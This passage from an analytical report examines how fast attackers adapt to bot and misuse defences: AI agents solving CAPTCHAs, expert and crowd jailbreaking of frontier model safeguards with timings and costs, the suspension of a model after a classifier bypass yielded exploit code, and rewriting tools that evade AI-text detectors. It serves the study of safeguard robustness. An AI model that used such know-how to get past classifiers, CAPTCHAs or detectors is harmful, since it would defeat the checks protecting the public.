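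*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), by Andrew Searles and colleagues, is the largest comparison of people and bots, with 1,400 people solving 14,000 CAPTCHAs. Where the study could compare the two, bots were right 85% to 100% of the time and people 50% to 85%, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (2026) in *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类*. Because people failed these CAPTCHAs more often than bots did, a correct answer is no longer evidence that the solver is human.

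That comparison is somewhat unfair to people. The bots' scores came from earlier papers written to show that an attack worked, and the bots and people didn't attempt the same puzzles. The participants were also paid online workers, who may have hurried. Still, *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 people using a real university service, recommended retiring the version of reCAPTCHA with image puzzles. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) describes that version as still widely deployed.

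Designers have since moved to puzzles that require several steps, such as rotating an object to match another or clicking symbols in order. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents (models that operate a web browser themselves) on these puzzles. The best agent solved 40%, while people solved 93%. Later in 2025, *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, by the bot-detection company Roundtable, tested three models on live reCAPTCHA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. GPT-5 scored lower largely because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles timed out.

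Results from 2026 are higher but uneven:

| Published | Test | Best AI result | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 20 types of puzzle | 40% | 93% |
| 2025 | Live reCAPTCHA | 60% | Not reported |
| June 2026 | 10 types of puzzle | 90% | Not reported |
| September 2026 | 20 types of puzzle | 72% | 94% |
| September 2026 | reCAPTCHA images | 85% | Not reported |

The first and fourth rows are the closest to a like-for-like comparison. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) took its puzzle types from *Open CaptchaWorld* but used new examples and a different interface. Its best result came from a small model that the researchers had trained on such puzzles. The best of three commercial models without that training scored 69%, so the rise from 40% isn't only due to special training. Two of the three were already out of date, because Claude Sonnet 4 is from 2025 and OpenAI had released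 GPT-6 by September 2026.

A weak solver can quickly become a good one. Before training, the small model solved 11% of the puzzles, mainly because it seldom pressed the submit button. After practice on 12,000 puzzles, it solved 70.5%. Someone who tested only the untrained model would have thought these CAPTCHAs much stronger than they were.

Good models still fail some CAPTCHAs. *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) found that exact counting, geometry and steps in a fixed order remained major sources of failure. In September, Anthropic published a transcript in which a Claude model so capable that the company restricts access to it went over one image puzzle repeatedly until the puzzle expired (Schneier 2026, *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*). The same month, 爱范儿 reported that GPT-6 had passed all 48 levels of a game made of absurd CAPTCHAs, which include parking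 a car and drawing a perfect circle. One transcript and one game don't establish a success rate, but they show that results depend heavily on the model and the puzzle.

For a while, AI could solve CAPTCHAs but cost too much to be worth using. Salman and Bicakci list a 2025 solver called Halligan, which solved 61% of puzzles from 26 families of CAPTCHA at $24 per 1,000, about ten times what human workers charged. Their own solver runs on the user's computer and has no fee per puzzle, so human workers may be losing their price advantage.

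Their solver may also weaken the defenders' old advantage. In 2010 a new CAPTCHA design could make a $10,000 program worthless, but a solver that retrains itself loses much less when the images change. In a one-year simulation, the CAPTCHA's operator altered its images every month to confuse the solver, which recovered each time without human help. However, the simulated operator altered only the images, and a real one could change the task.

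### Hidden scores

Google was already relying less on puzzles when it announced the image version in December 2014. The new reCAPTCHA calculated a risk score from information about the visitor's browser and past use of Google's services. Visitors with a good score only had to tick a box, and others got a puzzle. Sivakorn and colleagues noticed that the most suspicious visitors got difficult distorted text, even though software could read it. They thought Google was using these puzzles against paid human solvers, who solve them slowly. A later version, reCAPTCHA v3, scores visitors in the background.

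The score also had flaws, and Sivakorn and colleagues got a single computer through 52,000 to 60,000 tick-box tests a day. Google changed the scoring after they reported this, but the researchers don't say when, so the response time is unknown.

Checking how a visitor behaves can still stop programs that know the right answer. Song and colleagues ran the same types of puzzle with and without a check on whether the clicks and drags were consistent with a genuine attempt. With the check, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45%. The researchers wrote the check's rules for their benchmark, so these figures don't show how often the models would pass Google's scoring. The models also had no special training for the check. Such training might raise their scores, since Zhang and colleagues' small model improved enormously with training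 on ordinary puzzles.

It is much harder to measure a lag for hidden scoring than for a puzzle:

- **The start is unclear.** A new puzzle is visible to everyone on the day it appears, but a company can change its scoring at any time without telling anyone.
- **Failures are ambiguous.** A researcher whose program fails can't tell whether it gave a wrong answer or had a bad score.
- **Successes go unnoticed.** If a bot gets a good score, the website counts it as a person, so even the owner may not know when bots began to get through.

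Outside tests measure a system only as it was on the day of the test. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five systems that work without a visible puzzle and found significant differences in how well they detected AI agents. One of the five was Roundtable's own product.

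## AI safeguards tested by experts

AI companies ask experts to attack their safeguards, often before releasing a model, so they know more about those safeguards than a website owner, who may never learn when bots began to beat the site's hidden score. Some of the experts record how long they took, and their timings are the best evidence of how much work it takes to defeat an AI safeguard. But the timings are in hours of skilled work under unusual conditions, and forecasting how quickly attackers will adapt requires an estimate in days.

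### The layers of a safeguard

Someone who wants forbidden help from a leading AI model usually has to get past several defences. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three main layers (a system card is the safety document that a company publishes with a model):

- **Refusal training.** OpenAI trains the model itself to decline harmful requests.
- **Classifiers on requests and answers.** A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking. A slower model then reads them and blocks answers that are too dangerous. On the two more capable versions of GPT-5.6, other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause an answer for checking.
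- **Account monitoring.** OpenAI looks for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations and can restrict or ban the account.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks, then tried the best one on a benchmark of hacking tasks, with and without the classifiers' blocking. With blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, almost the same as without the jailbreak (83.6%). With blocking on, it solved 10.0%. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and the figure fell to 0%, though only for that jailbreak. In a separate test of deliberately difficult cases, the classifiers caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology conversations and 80.6% of the dangerous cyber ones.

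### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, such as an answer to one forbidden question. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker doesn't have to redesign it for each one.

OpenAI worries more about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones because a serious cyberattack would take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would need far more resources, and the model would do the work less well. A narrow jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard has failed at its main purpose. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies explained that this is partly why outsiders get a confused picture. People post examples of a new model producing something harmful soon after its release, while the company reports that the model is very robust, and both can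 be right because they are describing different requests.

Testers also disagree about how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. FAR.AI requires it to work on at least 75% of a domain's test requests, while Anthropic once required detailed answers to all ten questions on a list.

### The AI Security Institute's timings

The longest public series of timings comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body where Davies leads work on jailbreaks. By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 leading models, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it attacked. Under these jailbreaks, the models gave forbidden information about as accurately as similar models without safeguards would have.

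| Model | Type of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| One unnamed model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyber misuse | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Cyber misuse | Often within hours, in every round |

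People often cite the roughly 40-fold increase, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, as evidence that safeguards are improving. Safeguards probably are improving, but the two timings measure somewhat different things. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the tester used a publicly known weakness against the earlier model but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the time someone else spent finding the weakness. If that took three hours, the total would be a little over three hours, and the improvement only about twofold. The comparison also covers only two models, which AISI doesn't name.

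Safeguards also vary between companies. Davies said that a universal jailbreak took about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and about five hours for others. An average of these times would be accurate for almost none of the models.

In spring 2026 AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including long agentic tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The six hours can't be compared directly with the earlier seven, which were for biological misuse.

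AISI and OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before its launch on 9 July 2026. AISI reported jailbreaks, and OpenAI changed the system in response. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and these didn't seem to lower the model's scores on hacking benchmarks.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did better. Four private firms attacked its safeguards, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, reports that none found a jailbreak that met the criteria, which included unlocking forbidden behaviour and leaving the model able to do the work. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then worked to block them. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

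The firms' result is a censored case measured in effort, but OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they spent, so it can't be compared with AISI's timings. The result also doesn't mean that Astra would have withstood AISI's testing. The same kind of private testing took place before GPT-5.6 launched, and OpenAI fixed everything those firms found, but AISI kept finding more.

### Capability and investment

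AISI found that more capable models resisted attack only slightly better on average. It used data from a public competition, run with the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models, and compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, which means that differences in GPQA score accounted for just under 10% of the variation in resistance. A model's GPQA score alone is therefore a weak predictor of how well its safeguards resist attack.

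AISI and Davies think the amount of work a company puts into its safeguards matters most. Nobody has measured this in the same way, because companies don't publish what they spend. The best evidence is the model that took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Extra safeguards for biology can explain the difference, but capability can't, because the model was equally capable in both tests.

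FAR.AI found a similar pattern in successive models from SpaceXAI. An expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was no better in chemistry, explosives, cyber, or radiological and nuclear threats. A forecast for a model's safeguards as a whole could therefore be badly wrong even if it were right for one domain.

### What jailbreaks cost FAR.AI

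FAR.AI measured how much money attacks took, whereas AISI measured how much time they took. In FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from four companies on 360 harmful requests, divided equally among five domains. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from mostly public components, and one experienced tester built another 500 by hand. To save money, they first ran each attack on eight requests per domain and ran it on the rest only if it kept succeeding.

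| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 if one exists |

Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were tested in the week of 13 July, after Fable 5 was suspended in June. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested two weeks before the other three.

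The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is the total that Timm and colleagues spent on random attacks against the model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They count a jailbreak if it works in at least one domain, and they found none for Grok 4.5 in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, nevertheless describes a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain.

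Real attackers need only one jailbreak, but they want to know that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which is roughly:

cost = price per attempt × number of attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

It also corrects for many of the successful attacks being near-copies of each other. By this method, a universal jailbreak cost between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random attacks produced no universal jailbreaks in biology for either model. In the cyber domain, Grok 4.5's cost is $24 by simple division and $206 by this method. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

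The $14,200 for the two strongest models is a lower limit, and it depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. Suppose a share *p* of all random attacks would work. The chance that 1,000 of them all fail is:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

This is 5% when *p* is about 0.003. After 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that at most about 3 in 1,000 random attacks would work, so an attacker would need more than 300 tries on average. If FAR.AI had tested 10,000 attacks and found nothing, this minimum number of tries would have been about ten times as high, even though the models were the same.

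The weaker models may be easier to break than these costs suggest. When people checked 600 of the responses, they found that FAR.AI's automated graders had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. On the other hand, the costs include only what the AI company charges for using its model, not the attacker's time, the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit or the price of replacing banned accounts.

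### How two testers can disagree about one model

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, in the cyber domain or any other. AISI defeated the cyber safeguards of both within hours. The two results are compatible because the tests differed in several ways:

- **Adaptation.** FAR.AI wrote its attacks in advance and didn't change them in response to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues left out methods that do, because of the expense, although they note that such methods can be particularly effective against the strongest models. AISI's testers could adapt as they went. In February 2026 AISI also announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.
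- **Access.** AISI could see much more of GPT-5.6's safeguards than an ordinary customer can. FAR.AI used the same interface as any paying developer.
- **Version.** AISI attacked GPT-5.6 before launch, and OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it reported. FAR.AI tested the released model a few days later. It also tested GPT-5.5 after OpenAI had updated that model's safeguards.
- **Task.** FAR.AI scored answers in a chat. AISI also had the models carry out long tasks, which give an attacker more opportunities.

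A skilled attacker might therefore spend far less than $14,200. If an expert charges $200 an hour, the six hours AISI spent on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200. FAR.AI's figures are more useful for predicting how well a model will resist people who copy known attacks, while AISI's are closer to what a capable, well-informed attacker could do.

### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier bounty programme in which Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype safeguard that used classifiers to screen both the requests to a Claude model and its answers. Participants could win up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

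The prototype also refused too many harmless requests for Anthropic to use it in practice, so the company developed a version that refused far fewer. From 3 to 10 February 2025, the company ran a public challenge with eight levels. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

The two efforts took similar numbers of hours but ended differently, perhaps because the safeguard had changed or perhaps because of luck. Only one person in 339 found a universal jailbreak, so a slightly different group could easily have found none. Most of the 3,700 hours came from people who failed, many of whom probably tried the same things, while AISI's seven hours cover only the time of a specialist who succeeded. The ratio between the two figures therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's classifiers were 500 times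 as strong.

### From expert hours to days

How many days a safeguard lasts depends on how many people attack it, as with the hypothetical safeguard that took 500 hours to defeat. Participants in the public challenge put in 3,700 hours in one week. One person working 40 hours a week would have needed nearly two years to put in the same time.

To turn AISI's hours into days, a forecaster would need at least two more numbers:

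days = expert hours × handicap ÷ hours of attack per day

The handicap is how many times longer real attackers take than AISI's testers. Suppose it is 20. The six hours for GPT-5.5 become 120 hours of work. Ten people who share what they learn and each spend two hours a day would finish in six days, while one person spending an hour a day would need four months. If the handicap is 100, the lone attacker needs 600 days. Nobody has published a measurement of it, and there are good reasons to think that it varies widely:

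- **Access.** AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the model that checks GPT-5.6's answers, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. Real attackers see none of this. Like a researcher whose program fails a CAPTCHA with hidden scoring, they may not know which layer stopped them.
- **Skill.** Davies's team had been attacking leading models for two years at the time of the talk. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a jailbreak like the one that took over seven hours.
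- **Cooperation.** In work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes and versions of its models with some guardrails removed. It also switched off some safeguards during testing so that AISI could examine others separately.
- **Account bans.** A real attacker who sends hundreds of forbidden requests may lose the account. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI can also make the model refuse more requests from users it considers high-risk, so the attacker's early failures can make later attempts harder. A test that lasts a few hours with some enforcement switched off reveals little about this layer.

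Nearly all of these differences make real attackers slower. The main thing that speeds them up is their number, because a popular model may have thousands of people trying to jailbreak it, and only one has to succeed and share the method. Attackers can also choose the model with the weakest safeguards that is good enough for their purpose, including models whose files anyone can download. A criminal who gives up on GPT-5.6 Sol may still get the help from Grok 4.5 without defeating the stronger safeguard.

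The calculation also holds only if the company doesn't repair the safeguard while people are attacking it. If the company changes its classifiers every month, the group that needs six days will probably finish before the next change, but the lone attacker who needs four months may have to start again several times and might never finish. A small difference in skill or numbers could therefore decide whether attackers succeed in a week or not at all.

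It is also unclear how to count AISI's jailbreaks when measuring lag as it was measured for older detectors. AISI first defeated GPT-5.6's safeguards before the public could use the model, so the lag from release to first bypass is negative, as it was for the cat-and-dog CAPTCHA on Microsoft's Club Bing. The lag to use in the wild has to be measured separately, because AISI reported its jailbreaks to OpenAI and didn't publish them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks it knew about, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

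## AI safeguards after public release

Once a model is public, anyone can attack its safeguards, and some of those who succeed announce it. Their announcements have calendar dates, which the experts' timings lack. In the best-documented case, Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it because the US government had learned of a way around its safeguards.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

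Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it. Fable 5 was for the public. When its classifiers flagged a request as too risky, the system passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

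Testers, including the US government and AISI, spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. CyberScoop pointed out at the time that Anthropic hadn't specified whether the testers found any partial ones.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from release |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 0 |
| About 11 June | A well-known jailbreaker claims to have bypassed the safeguards | About 2 |
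| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, and Anthropic suspends both models | 3 |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | 17 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | 21 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier | 22 |
| 7 August | Anthropic loosens the biology safeguards | 59 |
| 1 September | Anthropic publishes the system card for Fable 5.1, the next version | 84 |

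Someone using the name Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, posting screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* replied that Pliny had talked the model out of refusing, which is possible with nearly all models, but hadn't defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous requests. The spokesperson also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. However, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks had been bypassed.

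The Amazon researchers had more effect. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government knew of their report by 12 June, so they needed at most three days if they started when the model came out. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

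### How dangerous the bypass was

The government has said little in public about its reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order came without specific details of the security concern. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), an official complained partly about the company's behaviour, saying its "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. Bove also cited a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

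Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models the company tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than Fable 5. In *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (Lyons, 2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said she was the only outside expert to have read the research and that it didn't describe a jailbreak.

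Weaker models could match Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which is good evidence that the answers in the report were harmless but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. They could match it because these vulnerabilities were easy to find, and the worry is about what Fable 5 would have done with harder ones. Anthropic says the technique didn't unlock any of the model's special abilities, but to judge that claim, outsiders would need to see how hard anyone tried to unlock them.

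Anthropic's own account also changed a little. On 12 June it described a demonstration that identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Only its 30 June account includes the exploit code. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block exploit development, so the bypass did get something past them that Anthropic had meant to stop, even if the code was simple. But the government has never publicly shown that the bypass led to a harmful result, and Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had sent it such a result.

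### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a variation on it or something unrelated.

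Anthropic knew of the bypass by 12 June and released the fix publicly on 1 July, so it took at least 19 days to respond, and at most 22 unless somebody reported the bypass before the model's release. The engineering may have taken much less time, because Anthropic couldn't bring the model back until the government agreed. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quoted a news report in which a source close to the administration suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Secretary said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity.

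Withdrawing the model was itself a response, and it took hours. The public could use the bypass for at most about three days. An AI company can withdraw the model that its safeguard protects, though in this case every customer lost access for 19 days. The owner of a spam filter can rarely do the equivalent, since switching off the filter lets all the spam through and switching off email would be worse.

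The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase. The safeguards were already strict at launch, when the blogger thezvi estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that something like 5% of ordinary queries triggered them. Two months after the repair, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, so at least some of the increase was temporary.

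### How long the safeguards held

The answer depends almost entirely on what counts as a bypass:

| Event | Lag from release on 9 June |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak already known from other models works on Fable 5 | 0 days |
| First public claim of a bypass (disputed) | About 2 days |
| The government learns of Amazon's bypass | At most 3 days |
| First universal jailbreak | More than 21 days (censored on 30 June) |
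| First seriously harmful use by a real attacker | Unknown |

The first row comes from *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026). Hall's company, 0DIN, runs a bounty programme for AI flaws. It found that 11 jailbreaks from its collection worked on Fable 5 on the first day, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for the model before that, Opus 4.7. This suggests a large improvement, but the suspension cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum. The count also doesn't measure how much harm any of the jailbreaks could do, and 0DIN has a commercial interest in showing that new models have flaws.

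The universal jailbreak is a censored case, since Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered one. Counting 21 days overstates how long the public had to look, because Fable 5 was offline for most of that time. Ordinary users had been able to attack the model for only about three days by 30 June. A fair record would exclude the suspension and resume counting on 1 July.

No one seems to have publicly reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 since then. FAR.AI tried 1,500 prepared attacks in mid-July and found none. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, states that the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. By then the public had had about 65 days of access to Fable 5.

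But the September claim is narrower than the June one. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, and effective on a model that gives attackers a lot of help. A universal jailbreak that took a specialist three months to develop might not qualify. The September statement alone therefore doesn't justify extending the censored lag from 21 days to 84.

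Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Attackers have less reason to work on an old model once a better one is available, so Fable 5 may never have a universal jailbreak on record simply because people stopped looking for one.

### Why a cautious safeguard can seem to fail sooner

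Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that it thinks are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Someone who gets only a little way past the classifier is still within the margin, so the model helps them with something that wasn't dangerous anyway. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it classes all the jailbreaks reported by 30 June as minor ones of this kind.

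Measuring lag by the time to first bypass can make a company with a wider margin look worse. Suppose one company blocks only requests to build ransomware, while another also blocks requests to look for bugs in a web page. The second company's safeguard is stricter, but there are far more ways to bypass it, most of them harmless, so somebody will probably report a first bypass sooner.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

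One solution is to grade jailbreaks and time only the serious ones. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the suspension, and Anthropic published an early version once Fable 5 was back. It has four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond what they can already do with existing tools, including other AI models.
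- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A published jailbreak gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work and remains confidential gets zero.

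The four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the sum seems too low for the risk, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Based on Anthropic's account, the technique Amazon found would probably be rated CJS-0.

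How much capability a jailbreak adds depends on when it happens. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that did the same thing would be rated CJS-0.

This scale is reasonable for deciding how urgently one company should respond, but it would be a poor way to track the danger from AI as a whole. If a competitor released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 would be rated less severe, even though attackers could do more than before.

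The scale could still help to measure lags, because the date of the first CJS-3 jailbreak is much more useful than the date of the first jailbreak of any kind. The definition would have to include the grading date, though, because a confidential technique can move up the scale when it becomes public, and any technique can move down when other tools catch up. The companies involved would also be grading failures of their own products, so outsiders would need enough detail to check the scores.

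### When the owner changes the detector

On 7 August, Anthropic announced an 85% cut in Fable 5's biology blocks, which was not a response to attackers. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because developing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which allowed users to get help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons.

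Blocked requests fell by 85%, but most of those requests were probably harmless, so the fall doesn't mean the safeguard became 85% weaker. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions, but it didn't publish before-and-after figures for how many dangerous requests got through.

Anthropic tightened the cyber safeguards on 1 July because of the Amazon report. But Fable 5.1, like Opus 5 before it, lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. This is most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do, so by September Anthropic largely permitted an act that had led to Fable 5's suspension in June. Anyone counting bypasses over the summer would have to record which rules were in force on each date. Otherwise, the safeguards would seem to improve merely because Anthropic had stopped forbidding something.

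### Detectors of AI-written text

Universities have had a slower contest with rewriting tools. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many of them use, launched a detector of AI-written text on 4 April 2023. Undetectable AI, a service that rewrites text to evade such detectors, opened in May. That was between one and two months after Turnitin's launch and about four months after the launch of GPTZero, another popular detector, in January 2023.

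Sellers may exaggerate, so the sale of an evasion tool doesn't prove that it works. Nobody knows when a student first got a rewritten essay past Turnitin's detector. General paraphrasing tools were already available when the detector launched, so it could have happened on the first day.

In 2024 Turnitin began to identify AI-written text that had been through a paraphrasing tool, and in August 2025 it added detection aimed at services that disguise AI writing. The August update came about 27 months after Undetectable AI opened, while Anthropic's repair took roughly three weeks. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic had one technique to block and a government waiting for it to act, while Turnitin faced many competing services that could keep changing.

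Detectors' results vary a lot in independent tests. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that one commercial detector, Pangram, made almost no errors on medium-length and long passages and still worked after a rewriting tool had altered the text. GPTZero did well on unaltered text but missed around half of the rewritten passages. The study didn't include Turnitin, so it doesn't show whether Turnitin's 2025 update worked. It does suggest that more than two years after rewriting tools went on sale, they hadn't defeated detectors in general.

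Some detectors fail even without evasion tools. OpenAI released its own detector in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. In OpenAI's tests at launch, it correctly flagged only 26% of AI-written text. Those six months don't show how quickly students adapted, because the detector had never worked well.

### Misuse that nobody reports

Public reports come mostly from people who want others to know what they found. Pliny has a reputation as a jailbreaker, 0DIN sells security services, and Amazon is one of Anthropic's partners. A criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep quiet, as do the developers of CAPTCHA-solving programs and a student whose rewritten essay gets a good mark.

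Companies can look for misuse in their own records. After Pliny's claim, Anthropic reviewed recent use of Fable 5 and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. It also requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. Checking records is better than relying on volunteers, but a reviewer may overlook the same disguised request that the classifier missed. If Anthropic learned in September of a technique attackers had used in June, the ordinary records from June could also already be gone.

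Some misuse might not look like a bypass even to a careful reviewer. Before the release of Fable 5.1, the firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking its cyber safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions, however, the testers produced a working exploit by combining Fable 5.1's answers with help from a weaker model. Anthropic says that its policy allowed everything Fable 5.1 contributed, and that weaker models could probably have done as well alone. In a real attack of this kind, Anthropic would see only permitted conversations, and the victim could not tell from the exploit which models had helped write it.

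## What makes adaptation fast or slow

Spammers reportedly adapted to some of Hotmail's new filters within a week, while most spammers whose messages matched one SpamAssassin rule still hadn't adapted a year after the rule was published. The most likely explanation is that getting past Hotmail's filters paid much more, because they blocked spammers from reaching millions of readers. The same reasoning suggests which AI safeguards attackers will work hardest to defeat, but getting forbidden help from a model differs from selling pills by email in several ways that affect how quickly attackers adapt.

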